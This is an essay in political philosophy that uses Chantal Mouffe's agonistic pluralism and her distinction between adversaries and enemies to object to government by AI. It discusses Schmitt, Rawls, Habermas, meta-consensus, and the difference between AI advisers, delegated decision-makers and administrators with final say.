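# Agonistic Pluralism and the Adversary–Enemy Distinction as Objections to Government by AI

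## What is the agonistic objection to government by AI?

Agonistic pluralism is a theory of democracy in which lasting conflict between political opponents is normal and even healthy, so long as the opponents accept each other's right to take part. The name comes from the Greek *agon*, a contest. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe developed the best-known version of the theory, in opposition to philosophers who hoped that citizens could agree on the basic terms of their common life by reasoning fairly together. The agonistic objection to government by AI extends her argument to a state in which an AI system makes the binding decisions, a case she was not writing about. The objection is that if such a system pursues a single objective and presents it as the rational one, people who want something else have no legitimate place in the political order, and their conflict with it comes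 back in more hostile forms.

Mouffe's *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000) sets out most of the reasoning behind the objection. Part of it comes from *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which she wrote with the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau. They argued that acts of power produce what a society takes to be objective facts about its own order, and that the order bears traces of what those acts excluded. They used "hegemony" to mean a contingent arrangement of power that has come to seem natural or neutral. Laclau also wrote about "empty signifiers", words such as "order" or "welfare" that unite very different demands because they have come to mean little on their own.

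The other source is Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt thought the distinction between friend and enemy defines politics, and he accused liberals of evading it by retreating into ethics and economics. Mouffe accepts much of that diagnosis but rejects his conclusion that liberal democracy is doomed.

Mouffe takes from this background a distinction between "the political", the ever-present possibility of antagonism in human relations, and "politics", the practices and institutions that try to order life under this condition. Antagonism is conflict between enemies, who deny each other's right to a place in the common order, while agonism is conflict between adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She thinks democratic politics should turn antagonism into agonism, but she does not think anyone can abolish antagonism.

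### The two models of democracy Mouffe opposes

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that "the people" could not rule in the classical sense in mass societies, and he redefined democracy as a system in which voters accept or reject leaders in competitive elections. Anthony Downs developed the idea in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Mouffe calls the result the aggregative model. Citizens bring mostly selfish interests and preferences to politics, parties organize around them, and voting and bargaining convert them into policy. In this model, there is no common good to discover, and heavy popular participation is, if anything, a hindrance.

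John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, the main philosophers of deliberative democracy, think that adding up preferences can produce a truce but not a legitimate decision. Legitimacy, in their view, comes from fair public reasoning among free and equal citizens. Rawls looks for principles that people would choose if they set aside their particular interests. Habermas wants a discussion in which everyone has the same chance to speak and to question, and anyone may challenge the agenda or the rules of debate. Neither expects agreement about religion or the good life, and Habermas leaves some disputes between interest groups to compromise. But both think that people can reach a rational consensus on fundamental political questions.

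Mouffe objects that both models leave out the passions and group loyalties that tie people to a political order. The citizen is a utility maximizer in one and a rational subject in the other.

Proposals for AI government also divide roughly into aggregative and deliberative kinds, which is one reason her criticism applies to them so easily. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, describes the physicist César Hidalgo's plan to give each citizen a personal bot that would negotiate legislation with other citizens' bots. He also describes Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", in which a central system infers what people want from their travel, purchases and searches. Both are forms of aggregative democracy with better tools. Lechterman then imagines a more ambitious system, an "algocrat" that reads everything anyone has ever digitized and governs by its own judgments about justice and the common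 good. Like deliberative democracy, the algocrat is meant to achieve an impartial standpoint, though Habermas could hardly approve of it, since the people affected take no part in the reasoning.

### Adviser, delegate, administrator

"Government by AI" can mean at least three arrangements, and the objection does not apply equally to them.

- An **adviser** analyses and recommends. Officials or voters decide.
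- A **delegated decision-maker** issues decisions itself, within goals that people set, and people can override it or take the power back.
- An **administrator with final say** makes binding public decisions by pursuing an objective, and nobody has the standing power to overrule it or replace the objective.

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), borrows a related classification from the debate over military drones. In a tax authority with a human "in the loop", algorithms pick targets for audit only when an official asks. With a human "on the loop", the system sorts through the data on its own and issues recommendations or even summonses, which officials may decline to carry out. With humans "out of the loop", the machines do everything. This classification concerns who handles the individual case, whereas the agonistic objection concerns who can reopen the objective. For example,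 a speed camera may fine drivers with no human in the loop, but parliament can still change the speed limit.

An objective function is the quantity that engineers build or train an AI system to maximize. It gives every outcome a score, and so ranks outcomes against one another. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, mentions traffic lights that keep cars moving while minimizing casualties. To do both, a system needs a rate of exchange. If *T* stands for the hours of travel time saved and *C* for the number of casualties, it might maximize

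*T* − *λC*,

where *λ* is the number of saved hours that would justify one more casualty. Traffic data can reveal how a change in signal timing affects *T* and *C*. They cannot settle *λ*. Somebody has to choose it, or accept a value that the system has picked up in training, and an objective for a whole government would contain a great many such rates.

An AI system can go from advising a government to making its decisions more easily than it might seem, without a coup or a malfunction. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines a team that builds an AI system called Landru to propose legislation. Its proposals are so good that politicians stop writing their own. When a politician later departs from its guidance with bad results, the public is outraged, and a referendum hands all policy decisions to Landru.

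The objection applies fully to an administrator with final say, such as Landru after the referendum. It barely applies to an adviser, because a minister who follows a machine's recommendation still has to answer for it, and the opposition can campaign against both. Delegated systems fall in between, and how strongly the objection applies to them depends on whether people can change the goals in practice or only have a formal right to do so. No state is known to have given an AI system the final say. Albania made one a minister in 2025, but only in name.

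### The case for rule by AI

Sætra's defence has three premises. First, people should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics. Second, a society should implement the policies that do best by that standard. Third, AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economic management. Sætra asked readers to imagine a "magical decision box" that accepts goals and constraints, beats human experts in every test, and reasons in a way nobody can work out. He did not claim that the third premise was true of the systems of 2020. He thinks a society should probably use the box, with human supervision and backup. He also insists that people keep control of fundamental values, so he is defending a delegated decision-maker, though one with a very wide remit.

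Defenders of government by AI first cite its competence. Sætra points to the AI Economist, an experimental system whose tax policies raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation. An AI government could also revise its policies continuously instead of waiting for the next parliament. Danaher does not advocate algocracy, but he accepts that algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields, and that an understaffed tax agency could catch far more evasion with them.

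Two other advantages claimed for government by AI are incorruptibility and consistency. Lechterman notes that automated politicians do not tire and are hard to bribe, and Sætra remarks that if power corrupts, a ruler without a corruptible nature has an obvious advantage. On consistency, Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation protects minorities by narrowing the discretion through which officials' unconscious biases work. Danaher does not fully endorse this argument. Programmers can carry their own biases into the code.

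The remaining virtue is freedom from faction. Landru could weigh every citizen's views equally and respond to them at any time, with no donors to please or election to win. Lechterman adds that an algocrat would not live among its subjects or collect the social privileges of a ruling class, so even philosophers who value democracy as a form of social equality might struggle to object. Some defenders see little new in this. James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues in the magazine *Reason* that bureaucracies are already algorithms in effect, and that automating them "simply removes bureaucrats and paper".

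This looks like the least secure of the four virtues, because real systems have makers and Sætra's magical box does not. Sætra himself concedes that putting AI in power means, in a sense, putting the companies and individuals who create it in power, and that most of them want to maximize profit.

The idea has public as well as philosophical support. Lechterman cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. More recently, Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota cited three rounds of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, conducted between March and August 2025, as evidence that people around the world already trust AI systems more than democratic ones. Respondents who say they would replace some politicians with AI are showing real interest in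 the idea, though they have not consented to be ruled by a machine.

### The argument in five steps

Most philosophical objections to AI rule find fault with the procedure. Danaher argues that legitimate decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that the opacity of complex algorithms limits both. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity matters because it leads to violations of duties that rulers owe the public, and that algorithms do not seem to owe such duties in the relevant sense. Slater thinks AI rule lacks authorization, since a community loses autonomy when it no longer makes its own decisions, even if the decisions are the ones it would have made. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, argues that rule by the most knowledgeable, whether human or artificial, denies a people the chance of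 collective moral achievement.

Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, comes closer to Mouffe. He notes that political objectives are often contested or ambiguous, and that the apparent neutrality of algorithms is most tempting where people are tired of ideological quarrels. But much of his argument depends on the claim that algorithms cannot cope with ambiguity, which is hard to defend now that language models routinely work with ambiguous prose.

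The agonistic objection does not depend on any such limit. Its proponents can accept that the administrator is competent, honest and perfectly transparent, and even that a majority voted for it.

1. No ranking of public ends is one that every reasonable citizen must accept.
2. An AI administrator governs by such a ranking, so any objective it pursues excludes some ends or subordinates them to others.
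3. If the administrator presents its objective as the rational one, people who reject the objective look mistaken or bad. They do not look like legitimate opponents.
4. The loyalties and passions that the objective excludes persist.
5. Excluded loyalties and passions tend to return in hostile forms, as antagonism instead of agonism.

The exclusion in step 2 is not objectionable by itself, because Mouffe insists that every consensus excludes something, as does every budget a parliament passes. She writes that some limits on legitimate conflict are unavoidable, but that people should acknowledge these limits as political instead of presenting them as demands of morality or reason. Whoever closes a debate has chosen to exclude the alternatives, and should take responsibility for that choice instead of invoking general principles. Saying "The system has computed the optimum" would be a way to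 avoid that responsibility.

Step 3 therefore holds only if the administrator claims to be neutral. A defender of AI rule might try to avoid it by having the administrator announce that its objective is one contestable programme among several. But freedom from faction was part of the case for having an AI administrator at all. An administrator that admits to serving one side's values has given up that advantage, and if nobody can vote it out, it looks worse than a party government. So the defender has a strong motive to keep the claim of neutrality that step 3 depends on.

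Steps 4 and 5 are predictions about how people behave, and Mouffe's paper gives little support for them. She warns that too much emphasis on consensus leads at first to apathy and can end in an explosion of antagonisms that democratic institutions cannot manage. As evidence she cites the gains of extreme right-wing parties in Europe at the end of the 1990s, and religious, moral and ethnic fundamentalisms, which she calls a direct consequence of the democratic deficit. She does not test that explanation against others, such as immigration or economic decline. If the predictions were false, the first three steps would still support a complaint about legitimacy, but not the warning about hostility. The objection would be weakened far more if step 1 were false. If there were a ranking of public ends that every reasonable citizen had to accept, an administrator could in principle pursue it, and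 the people who opposed that administrator really would be mistaken.

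## Why does Mouffe think a final rational consensus is impossible?

Rawls and Habermas both admit that real societies will fall short of full agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe (2000) goes much further and calls a consensus without exclusion a "conceptual impossibility", which would make it a contradiction in terms rather than a coherent ideal that societies never reach. She still held this view in *Agonistics* (2013), where she wrote that people must give up both the search for such a consensus and the hope of a perfectly reconciled society.

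Mouffe gives four reasons for thinking that a final rational consensus is impossible: values conflict, procedures depend on shared ways of living, every group identity depends on something outside it, and ending any debate involves an element of choice. These arguments come from different philosophers, and some are much stronger than others. Mouffe does not always distinguish between the conclusions they might support, which are that consensus is impossible, that it is only unlikely, and that people can reach it but never make it final.

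### Conflicting values and the search for neutral ground

Mouffe invokes Max Weber, the German sociologist who described the modern world as "disenchanted". Weber thought that people could learn from science how to achieve an end and what they would have to give up for it, but not which end to serve, and that religion no longer gave them a shared answer. The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin similarly held that basic values such as liberty and equality are plural and incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

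Suppose a town has to choose among three flood defences. The first saves every house but floods an old burial ground. The second saves the burial ground but loses forty houses. The third loses both the burial ground and the forty houses. Everyone can reason their way to rejecting the third plan, because it is worse than each of the others in one respect and better in none. If Berlin is right, reasoning may not settle the choice between the first two, because there is no fact about how many houses a burial ground is worth.

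Mouffe's main example is liberal democracy, which joins a liberal tradition of individual rights and the rule of law to a democratic tradition of equality and popular sovereignty. The two can conflict, since a majority may vote to curtail a right. Rawls and Habermas each claim to have reconciled them. Mouffe replies that Rawls puts rights first and Habermas puts popular sovereignty first, and that a society can only negotiate temporary settlements between them.

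Rawls and Habermas both accept that values conflict, and both try to mark off an area free of that conflict. Rawls assigns religious and moral doctrines to private life and looks for an "overlapping consensus" in public life, in which people with different doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Habermas separates ethics from morality. Ethical questions concern the good life and have answers that depend on a community's traditions, while moral questions concern justice and have answers valid for everyone.

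Mouffe argues that neither Rawls nor Habermas can maintain the separation he draws, and she takes much of her argument from their criticisms of each other, both of which she accepts. Habermas objected that Rawls could not avoid philosophical controversy, because Rawls's ideas of the "reasonable" and of the "person" already commit him to disputed views about rationality and truth. Rawls replied that Habermas's theory could not be purely procedural, because anyone designing a procedure has to consider what results it will produce.

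Mouffe's main criticism is of Rawls's use of the word "reasonable". For Rawls, reasonable people have, among other things, a lasting desire to honour fair terms of cooperation between free and equal citizens. Mouffe takes this to be an indirect way of describing people who accept liberalism, so that Rawls's consensus among the reasonable holds by definition. She agrees with Rawls that committed anti-liberals should be excluded from the political order, but objects to his presenting their exclusion as a moral requirement when she thinks it is a political decision. Anyone who dissented in his ideal society would then seem irrational or unreasonable.

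Mouffe gets some support from two deliberative democrats. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) discuss Jeremy Waldron's example of an overlapping consensus, in which Christian followers of Locke, secular followers of Locke, Kantians and admirers of John Stuart Mill could all support religious toleration for different reasons. But Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that all four groups are liberals of some kind, so the list will not extend very far. Waldron himself doubts that the four groups would support the same kind of toleration when a real dispute arose.

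Still, this doesn't show that neutral ground is impossible. Two philosophers' failure to draw a clean line is a reason to doubt that anyone can, but even a blurred line can separate the clear cases. Rawls also conceded more than Mouffe's picture of a society without politics suggests. He thought the more likely outcome was a family of competing liberal conceptions of justice. Mouffe reports this concession but criticizes him for still wanting the competition to end.

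Value pluralism also doesn't make anyone an enemy. Someone torn between a career and caring for a parent faces incommensurable values without having an opponent. Two neighbours can rank solitude and company differently without minding. Trouble starts when one decision has to bind them both, and even then hostility requires something more, such as an old grievance or a group that takes the decision as an insult. William Galston, a political theorist who follows Berlin and has worked in government, found it remarkable that departments with very different outlooks could still reach decisions together. According to Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, Mouffe exempts Berlin and a few others, including John Gray, from her charge that liberals fail to understand pluralism. But Gray's answer to conflicting values was a *modus vivendi*, a set of terms on which people live together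 without agreeing. If that is workable, people can keep disagreeing about values and still live together fairly peacefully.

### Procedures and forms of life

Mouffe argues that procedures always involve ethical commitments and that a purely neutral procedure cannot exist. This answers a reply Habermas could make, that people who disagree about ends can at least agree on a fair procedure. She bases this on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that a signpost does not settle how to follow it. A traveller could go in the direction of the finger or in the opposite one, and would need training in a practice to know which. People who want to communicate therefore have to agree in their judgements about cases as well as in their definitions. For example, the rule that everyone should have an equal chance to speak settles little until people agree about what counts as an interruption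 or a threat. Procedures work only within what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities and habits that give words their use.

Mouffe also claims that the obstacles to consensus are "ontological", meaning that they belong to the nature of communication. Habermas treats them as empirical, or practical, difficulties. In his view, people never quite set their particular interests aside, but they can approach the ideal discussion and judge real ones by it. Mouffe replies that the particular languages, habits and attachments that seem to obstruct discussion also make it possible, so removing them all would leave people with no means of discussing anything. She borrows Wittgenstein's image of slippery ice, where the lack of friction makes conditions in a sense ideal but also makes it impossible to walk.

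Habermas asks for equal chances to take part and for freedom from coercion. He never proposed a discussion among people without a culture, which is what Mouffe's argument works against. People can remove threats from a discussion without giving up their language. Mouffe would say that power also shapes identities and meanings, so nobody can cleanly remove the coercion. She may be right, but that would show only that no discussion is perfectly fair, which Habermas accepts. It would not show that the participants could never agree.

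Forms of life are also less separate than the argument requires. Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, uses Wittgenstein to explain how people come to understand forms of life other than their own. One person speaks or acts expecting a certain response. A surprising response reveals something about how the other person sees the world, so the speaker revises the expectation and tries again. Knops thinks that repeating this enough produces mutual understanding, and that Habermas's exchange of reasons works in much the same way. But he moves too easily from understanding to agreement, since an experienced negotiator may be able to predict every one of the other side's refusals without reaching a deal.

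Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist, provides a better test of how far Wittgenstein's point goes. Rorty agreed that nobody could justify liberal democracy from premises that every audience would accept, but he expected economic growth and the right "sentimental education" to build a worldwide consensus around liberal institutions. Mouffe thinks he was unfaithful to Wittgenstein because he never questioned the superiority of the liberal way of life. Rorty's position is still consistent, since everyone might come to agree without a proof that they had to. Wittgenstein wrote that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", and persuasion sometimes works. His remarks count against a *rational* consensus, in the demanding sense of one that reason alone could produce, but not against a consensus that depends on persuasion.

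### Every "we" needs a "they"

Mouffe takes the idea of a "constitutive outside" from Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher of deconstruction. An identity is defined by contrast with something it is not, and so depends on what it excludes. Mouffe insists that this is more than the truism that there is no "us" without a "them", because the outsider also reminds the group that it might have been otherwise and so prevents it from ever treating its identity as complete. This is her most ambitious argument. According to Jones, Rawls and Habermas blame an impasse on participants who fail to state their claims in reasonable terms, whereas Mouffe thinks conflict arises at the border of any group or meaning. She concludes that a consensus of everyone is impossible because it would require a "we" with no "they".

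But the outside need not contain any people. A community that defines itself by rejecting slavery contrasts itself with a practice, and could in principle include everyone alive. A nation may define itself against its own past. Mouffe might answer that such groups would not hold together for long without living rivals, but that is a prediction about human psychology. It does not follow from the concept of identity, so she would need evidence for it.

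A contrast need not be hostile. Danes and Swedes tell themselves apart without fighting. Mouffe agrees that an us–them relation can be a matter of simple difference, and says it turns into antagonism when people begin to see it as a relation between friends and enemies, in Schmitt's sense. She calls antagonism an "ever-present possibility" and says that democratic politics should make it less likely. If so, only the possibility of antagonism is ineradicable, just as war always remains possible between two peaceful states. This is a reason to preserve the institutions that keep disputes peaceful, but it does not show that any particular society must contain enemies.

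### Closing a debate is a decision

Mouffe also borrows the idea of undecidability from Derrida. When a rule fully determines the outcome, people only apply the rule and don't decide anything. A real decision is necessary only when rules and reasons leave more than one course open. Mouffe thinks fundamental political questions are like this, so ending an argument about them is always a choice. She draws support from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who wrote in a discussion of Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein that a democracy must hold a conversation about how good its justice is, and that the conversation must not have a victor.

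Mouffe welcomes undecidability because if a society ever settled what justice required and wrote it all into law, its members could no longer ask whether the law was just. She therefore calls pluralist democracy a "self-refuting ideal", since it would stop being pluralist once it was fully realized.

"Exclusion" has two meanings in Mouffe's argument. If a village votes unanimously to build a bridge, it excludes the option of a ferry but doesn't exclude any of the villagers. Mouffe is plainly right that every decision excludes other possibilities. But that doesn't show that every decision excludes some people, which she needs for her claim that no consensus can do without exclusion.

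Undecidability gives her a much better argument against a *final* consensus. Children who never voted for the bridge grow up in the village, and the river changes course. When repairs fall due, the villagers may discover that they had all agreed on a safe crossing but had meant different things by "safe". As with the signpost, a principle that everyone accepts does not settle how it applies to cases nobody had in mind, so somebody has to judge them when they come up. This gives Mouffe a real point against Rawls, who, as she reads him, wanted to fix the content of basic rights and liberties once and for all.

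### Does Mouffe's argument undermine itself?

Knops also accuses Mouffe of a performative contradiction, an objection he first made in *Agonism as Deliberation* (2007). Mouffe says that a universal rational consensus is impossible everywhere and in principle, and she offers reasons for everyone to accept this. Knops argues that she therefore relies on the possibility of the kind of agreement she denies. Habermas uses the same kind of argument to defend free discussion, since nobody can question the freedom to ask questions without exercising it.

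This refutation is too simple. A mathematician can prove that a problem has no solution, and a philosopher can conclude by reasoning that reasoning about justice has limits. Someone who offers an argument hopes that some readers will find it a good one, but she need not suppose that everybody could agree about politics. Mouffe's claim that acts of power constitute all "social objectivity" is more open to this objection, because it seems to include her own theory.

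Gürsözlü, who defends Mouffe, accepts that agonism is itself one more contingent order competing for hegemony, but argues that Mouffe can consistently speak of shared principles within it. Knops replies that if partial agreements are possible, some must be less partial than others, so a least partial agreement, one that includes everyone's interests, must at least be conceivable. This does not follow, because the least partial agreement available may still leave somebody out.

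Another critic, Fives, accuses Mouffe of relativism. She can answer that several forms of political order may be legitimate and that people can still tell just regimes from unjust ones. Her best defence against the charge of contradiction is probably a footnote in which she calls agonistic pluralism a "redescription" of liberal democracy, a term she takes from Rorty. She also compares coming to accept an adversary's view to a conversion, like a scientist's adoption of a new paradigm. Boomsma (2018), in *The Pluralism of Agonistic Pluralism*, concludes that whether to accept her concept of the political is ultimately a matter of conviction. This defence clears her of contradiction, but a redescription cannot prove that a consensus is impossible, even if it makes people notice conflicts they had overlooked.

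In *What Is Wrong with Agonistic Pluralism?* (2009), which Boomsma also discusses, Eva Erman objects that conflict presupposes shared norms. Mouffe defines enemies as people who have no common symbolic space. But people who shared nothing would not be in conflict, since neither side could recognize the other's claim as being about the same thing. This is a fair criticism of Mouffe's definition, and it suggests that even enemies have something to reason from. It doesn't show that reasoning would lead them to agree, since two claimants to a throne can agree about what a throne is and still disagree about who should have it.

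### Agreement about what is in dispute

Dryzek and Niemeyer reply more constructively that people can keep their disagreements and still agree on which disagreements are legitimate. They call this meta-consensus. They distinguish the values, beliefs and preferences that go into a political choice, and describe two kinds of agreement about each.

| Subject | Simple consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
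| Values | Which values should prevail | That the disputed values are legitimate |
| Beliefs | What effects a policy will have | That the disputed beliefs are credible |
| Preferences | Which policy to adopt | What the choice is between |

Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. One group cares most about the local community's need for access, believes the road meets this need, and wants to keep it open. A simple consensus on values would require everybody to put access first, or everybody to put the forest first. A meta-consensus on values would require only that those who want to close the road accept access as a legitimate concern, and that those who want to keep it open accept the same about the forest. The two sides could still disagree about the road indefinitely.

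Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that Mouffe herself needs something like a meta-consensus. She rejects differences that amount to subordination, so she must have standards for which claims deserve respect, and these must cover the content of the claims as well as how people behave when making them. Her "conflictual consensus" on liberty and equality does seem similar, though it is more demanding in one respect, since adversaries must share these two values, whereas parties to a meta-consensus need only recognize each other's values as legitimate.

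Mouffe could accept most of this and still insist that somebody decides which values are legitimate, and that this decision excludes some people. According to Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, those who reject the conflictual consensus remain enemies and cannot take part in the agonistic struggle. Dryzek and Niemeyer say that both the content of a meta-consensus and the way people arrive at it need critical scrutiny. The remaining disagreement is about whether a meta-consensus could ever include everyone. That is partly a question of fact, and Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, treat meta-consensus as something that good deliberation ought to produce and that researchers can look for. In any case, the idea is of little help to an AI administrator, because people who agree that access and rainforest are both legitimate concerns have not said how much of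 one to give up for the other, and that trade-off has to be specified in an objective function.

### What the objection to AI rule needs

Step 1 of the agonistic objection was that no ranking of public ends is one that every reasonable citizen must accept. This is much weaker than Mouffe's thesis, because it allows that citizens might all agree on a ranking, as long as they were not rationally required to, and it involves no claim about enemies or how identities form. Berlin's kind of value pluralism is enough to support step 1, so it does not need the constitutive outside, the shakiest of Mouffe's grounds.

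Even Rawls and Habermas could accept step 1. Rawls hoped for agreement on basic liberties and on the principles that govern social and economic inequality, but a government also has to decide how much lost sleep near an airport an earlier flight justifies, and whether to spend the next million on dialysis or on flood defences. Habermas leaves many disputes of this kind to compromise. An objective function has to rank the options even where their theories of consensus do not. A cautious designer could confine the administrator to conclusions that nobody could reasonably reject, but it could then only rule out the worst of the three flood defences, not choose between the other two.

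A defender of AI rule might still hope for a consensus that reason permits but does not require. Suppose every citizen did endorse one objective on the day it took effect. Step 1 would still be true, but nobody would have a reason to bring it up until somebody changed their mind or a case arose that the objective's supporters had not foreseen. Under an administrator with final say, citizens would then have no way to reopen the question.

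## What makes an opponent an adversary and not an enemy?

If reason doesn't settle how to rank public goals, some people will always live under a ranking they reject. Whether they become hostile may depend on how the winners regard them. Mouffe wants the winners to regard them as adversaries. She developed this idea in reply to Schmitt, who doubted that a people divided in this way could stay united.

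### Schmitt's enemy

The friend–enemy criterion comes from *The Concept of the Political*, whose first version Schmitt published in 1927. Schmitt thought politics has its own distinction, between friend and enemy, just as morality distinguishes good from bad, aesthetics beautiful from ugly, and economics profitable from unprofitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he meant public enmity between groups, not private dislike. Friends are people willing to fight and die together. Two groups are enemies if a war is possible between them in which members of each would kill members of the other simply for belonging to it.

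Schmitt's criterion doesn't specify what enemies fight about. Religion, language or class becomes political once it divides people into two camps that would fight if necessary, and when one such division fades, another may replace it. A group can therefore think its enemy morally good, and can despise people who are not its enemies. Schmitt claimed that a group exists politically only as long as it is willing to fight for its way of life, though he did not glorify war. He also claimed that only the group itself can judge when that way of life is under threat. He treated the group as a person acting in self-defence, who can't wait for somebody else's verdict, and concluded that a truly political conflict has no neutral arbiter.

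The analogy is weaker than it looks because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a political community can cease to exist while all its members go on living. Its identity depends partly on whom its members decide to oppose, so a group that names an enemy is also deciding what kind of group to be.

Schmitt's demand for homogeneity comes from a different text, his 1926 preface to the second edition of *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy*. Mouffe quotes his claim that democracy requires homogeneity and, if the need arises, the "elimination or eradication of heterogeneity". He defined democracy as the identity of rulers and ruled. On this definition, when a majority outvotes a minority, the result can count as the will of the whole people only if both sides share a more fundamental identity. Otherwise one faction is ruling another. The equality of all human beings can't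 provide this identity, because it excludes nobody and so can't determine who belongs to the people. Schmitt allowed that what the people share could vary. It was religious conviction among the English sects of the seventeenth century, and had mostly been nationality since the nineteenth. After 1933 he restated the theory in the racial language of the Nazis.

### What Mouffe keeps and what she rejects

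Mouffe accepts that a democracy needs a boundary, because nobody can count the people's votes without knowing who the people are. She uses this against proposals for world citizenship. A citizen of the world could perhaps appeal to international courts, but would not belong to any people that makes its own laws. She also agrees with Schmitt that neutral procedures are too weak a bond to hold a people together. But she replaces his requirement of homogeneity with "commonality", a bond strong enough to make a people and loose enough to allow different religions, moralities, cultures and parties.

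Mouffe rejects Schmitt's view that a people must either expel its divisions or be destroyed by them. She finds him inconsistent because he treated the unity of the state as a fact that politics only has to recognize, yet feared that pluralism would dissolve it. If unity can dissolve, somebody must have built it and must maintain it. Mouffe thinks that rival parties are always rebuilding it when they fight over what the people stands for. The line between "us" and "them" then runs inside the people as well as around it, and those on the losing side of an internal division are not permanent outsiders.

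Schmitt had considered something like this himself. In an essay on the ethics of the state, which Mouffe discusses, he granted that a state with several parties could stay unified as long as they all recognized the constitution as their common foundation. But he dismissed the arrangement as unstable, because the constitution could be reduced to mere rules of the game and the state would become a collection of shifting alliances. He and Mouffe therefore agree that opposed parties can share a constitution but disagree about whether this can last, which is largely a question of fact. The Weimar Republic, in which Schmitt was writing, is evidence for his view, while the many parliamentary democracies that have outlived it by decades are evidence for hers.

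### The legitimate enemy

Mouffe defines an adversary as "a legitimate enemy", and elsewhere she calls adversaries "friendly enemies". Adversaries accept liberty and equality as the principles of their common order but disagree about how to organize it. Mouffe calls this a conflictual consensus, and she lists liberal-conservative, social-democratic, neo-liberal and radical-democratic interpretations of the principles. In an argument about inheritance tax, for example, a neo-liberal may say that people should be free to leave their property to whomever they like, while a social democrat may say that children should start life as equals. Each can think the other's policy would be a disaster and work hard to defeat it. Mouffe asks only that they accept each other's right to defend their ideas, not that they approve of those ideas or be indifferent to them.

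Unlike enemies, adversaries share a political order in which the loser has a right to try again. Mouffe describes the enemy as somebody "to be destroyed", which may suggest that the difference is whether you want to kill your opponent. But *The real enmity of Carl Schmitt's concept of the political* argues that Schmitt's enemy has to exist for politics to exist, so political warfare can aim to defeat the enemy but not to annihilate it. If that reading is right, restraint about killing does not distinguish Mouffe's adversary from an enemy, since two states at war may observe strict limits without sharing such an order.

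Adversaries agree on a little more than the words "liberty" and "equality". Nobody in the argument about inheritance can say that the children of the poor are born to serve, and each side can accuse the other of betraying principles it claims to hold. In her article for Electra, Mouffe adds that adversaries accept both the institutions that embody these principles and the procedures of their own struggle. This gives the consensus more content, but it also makes agonism depend more on agreed procedures than her attacks on Habermas suggest.

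Mouffe insists that an adversary is more than a competitor. Two companies bidding to run a town's buses are competitors, because they want the same contract and neither objects to the bidding. Residents who want the town to run its own buses, free of charge, are challenging the bidding system itself. Similarly, Mouffe says in Electra that adversaries fight over how a society distributes power, under conditions that earlier victories have shaped. Lowndes and Paxton (2018), in *Can agonism be institutionalised?*, report that she compared the French presidential rivals Jacques Chirac and Lionel Jospin to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. This is an exaggeration, since Jospin's government had introduced a 35-hour working week that much of the French right opposed. The difference between competitors and adversaries is probably one of degree.

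Competitors can change sides easily, as when a manager moves from one bus company to the other. Mouffe describes an adversary's change of sides as more like a conversion. She takes the comparison from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists in rival paradigms disagree partly about what counts as a good solution, so a single experiment rarely settles their dispute. Someone who gives up neo-liberalism for social democracy may come to see unemployment as an injustice, when she once saw it as the labour market adjusting. She may also campaign beside people she used to campaign against. Her convictions and loyalties change together, which is why Mouffe speaks of a change of identity. Adversaries can compromise too, but Mouffe regards compromises as pauses in a continuing struggle.

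The comparison fits big changes of allegiance better than small ones. A voter who learns that the last rise in the minimum wage eliminated few jobs may support the next one without becoming a different person. Kuhn also thought that scientists had good reasons for preferring one paradigm to another, such as its accuracy and scope, though these reasons did not compel them. So adversaries have some reason to argue with each other, even if Mouffe is right that argument alone seldom converts anyone.

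### Who is still an enemy?

In Lowndes and Paxton's reading, Mouffe treats people as enemies if they threaten the democratic process or reject the conflictual consensus. A party that wanted to take the vote away from a religious minority would clearly be an enemy by this standard. Lowndes and Paxton also note that Mouffe never excludes anyone permanently.

Abortion is a harder case. According to Lowndes and Paxton, Mouffe discusses it as a dispute in which people could learn to recognize their opponents' right to defend their views. But supporters of abortion rights may say that their opponents deny liberty to women, and the opponents may reply that supporters deny equality to the unborn. Each side can then claim that the other has rejected the shared principles rather than interpreted them differently. They can't use Mouffe's definition to decide who is right, because they also disagree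 about what counts as interpreting a principle and what counts as rejecting it.

Somebody has to draw the line between adversaries and enemies, and Mouffe does not believe a neutral judge could do it. In her view, the line reflects the prevailing hegemony. In practice, legislators, courts and party leaders draw it according to the dominant interpretation of liberty and equality. She asks them to leave the line open to challenge.

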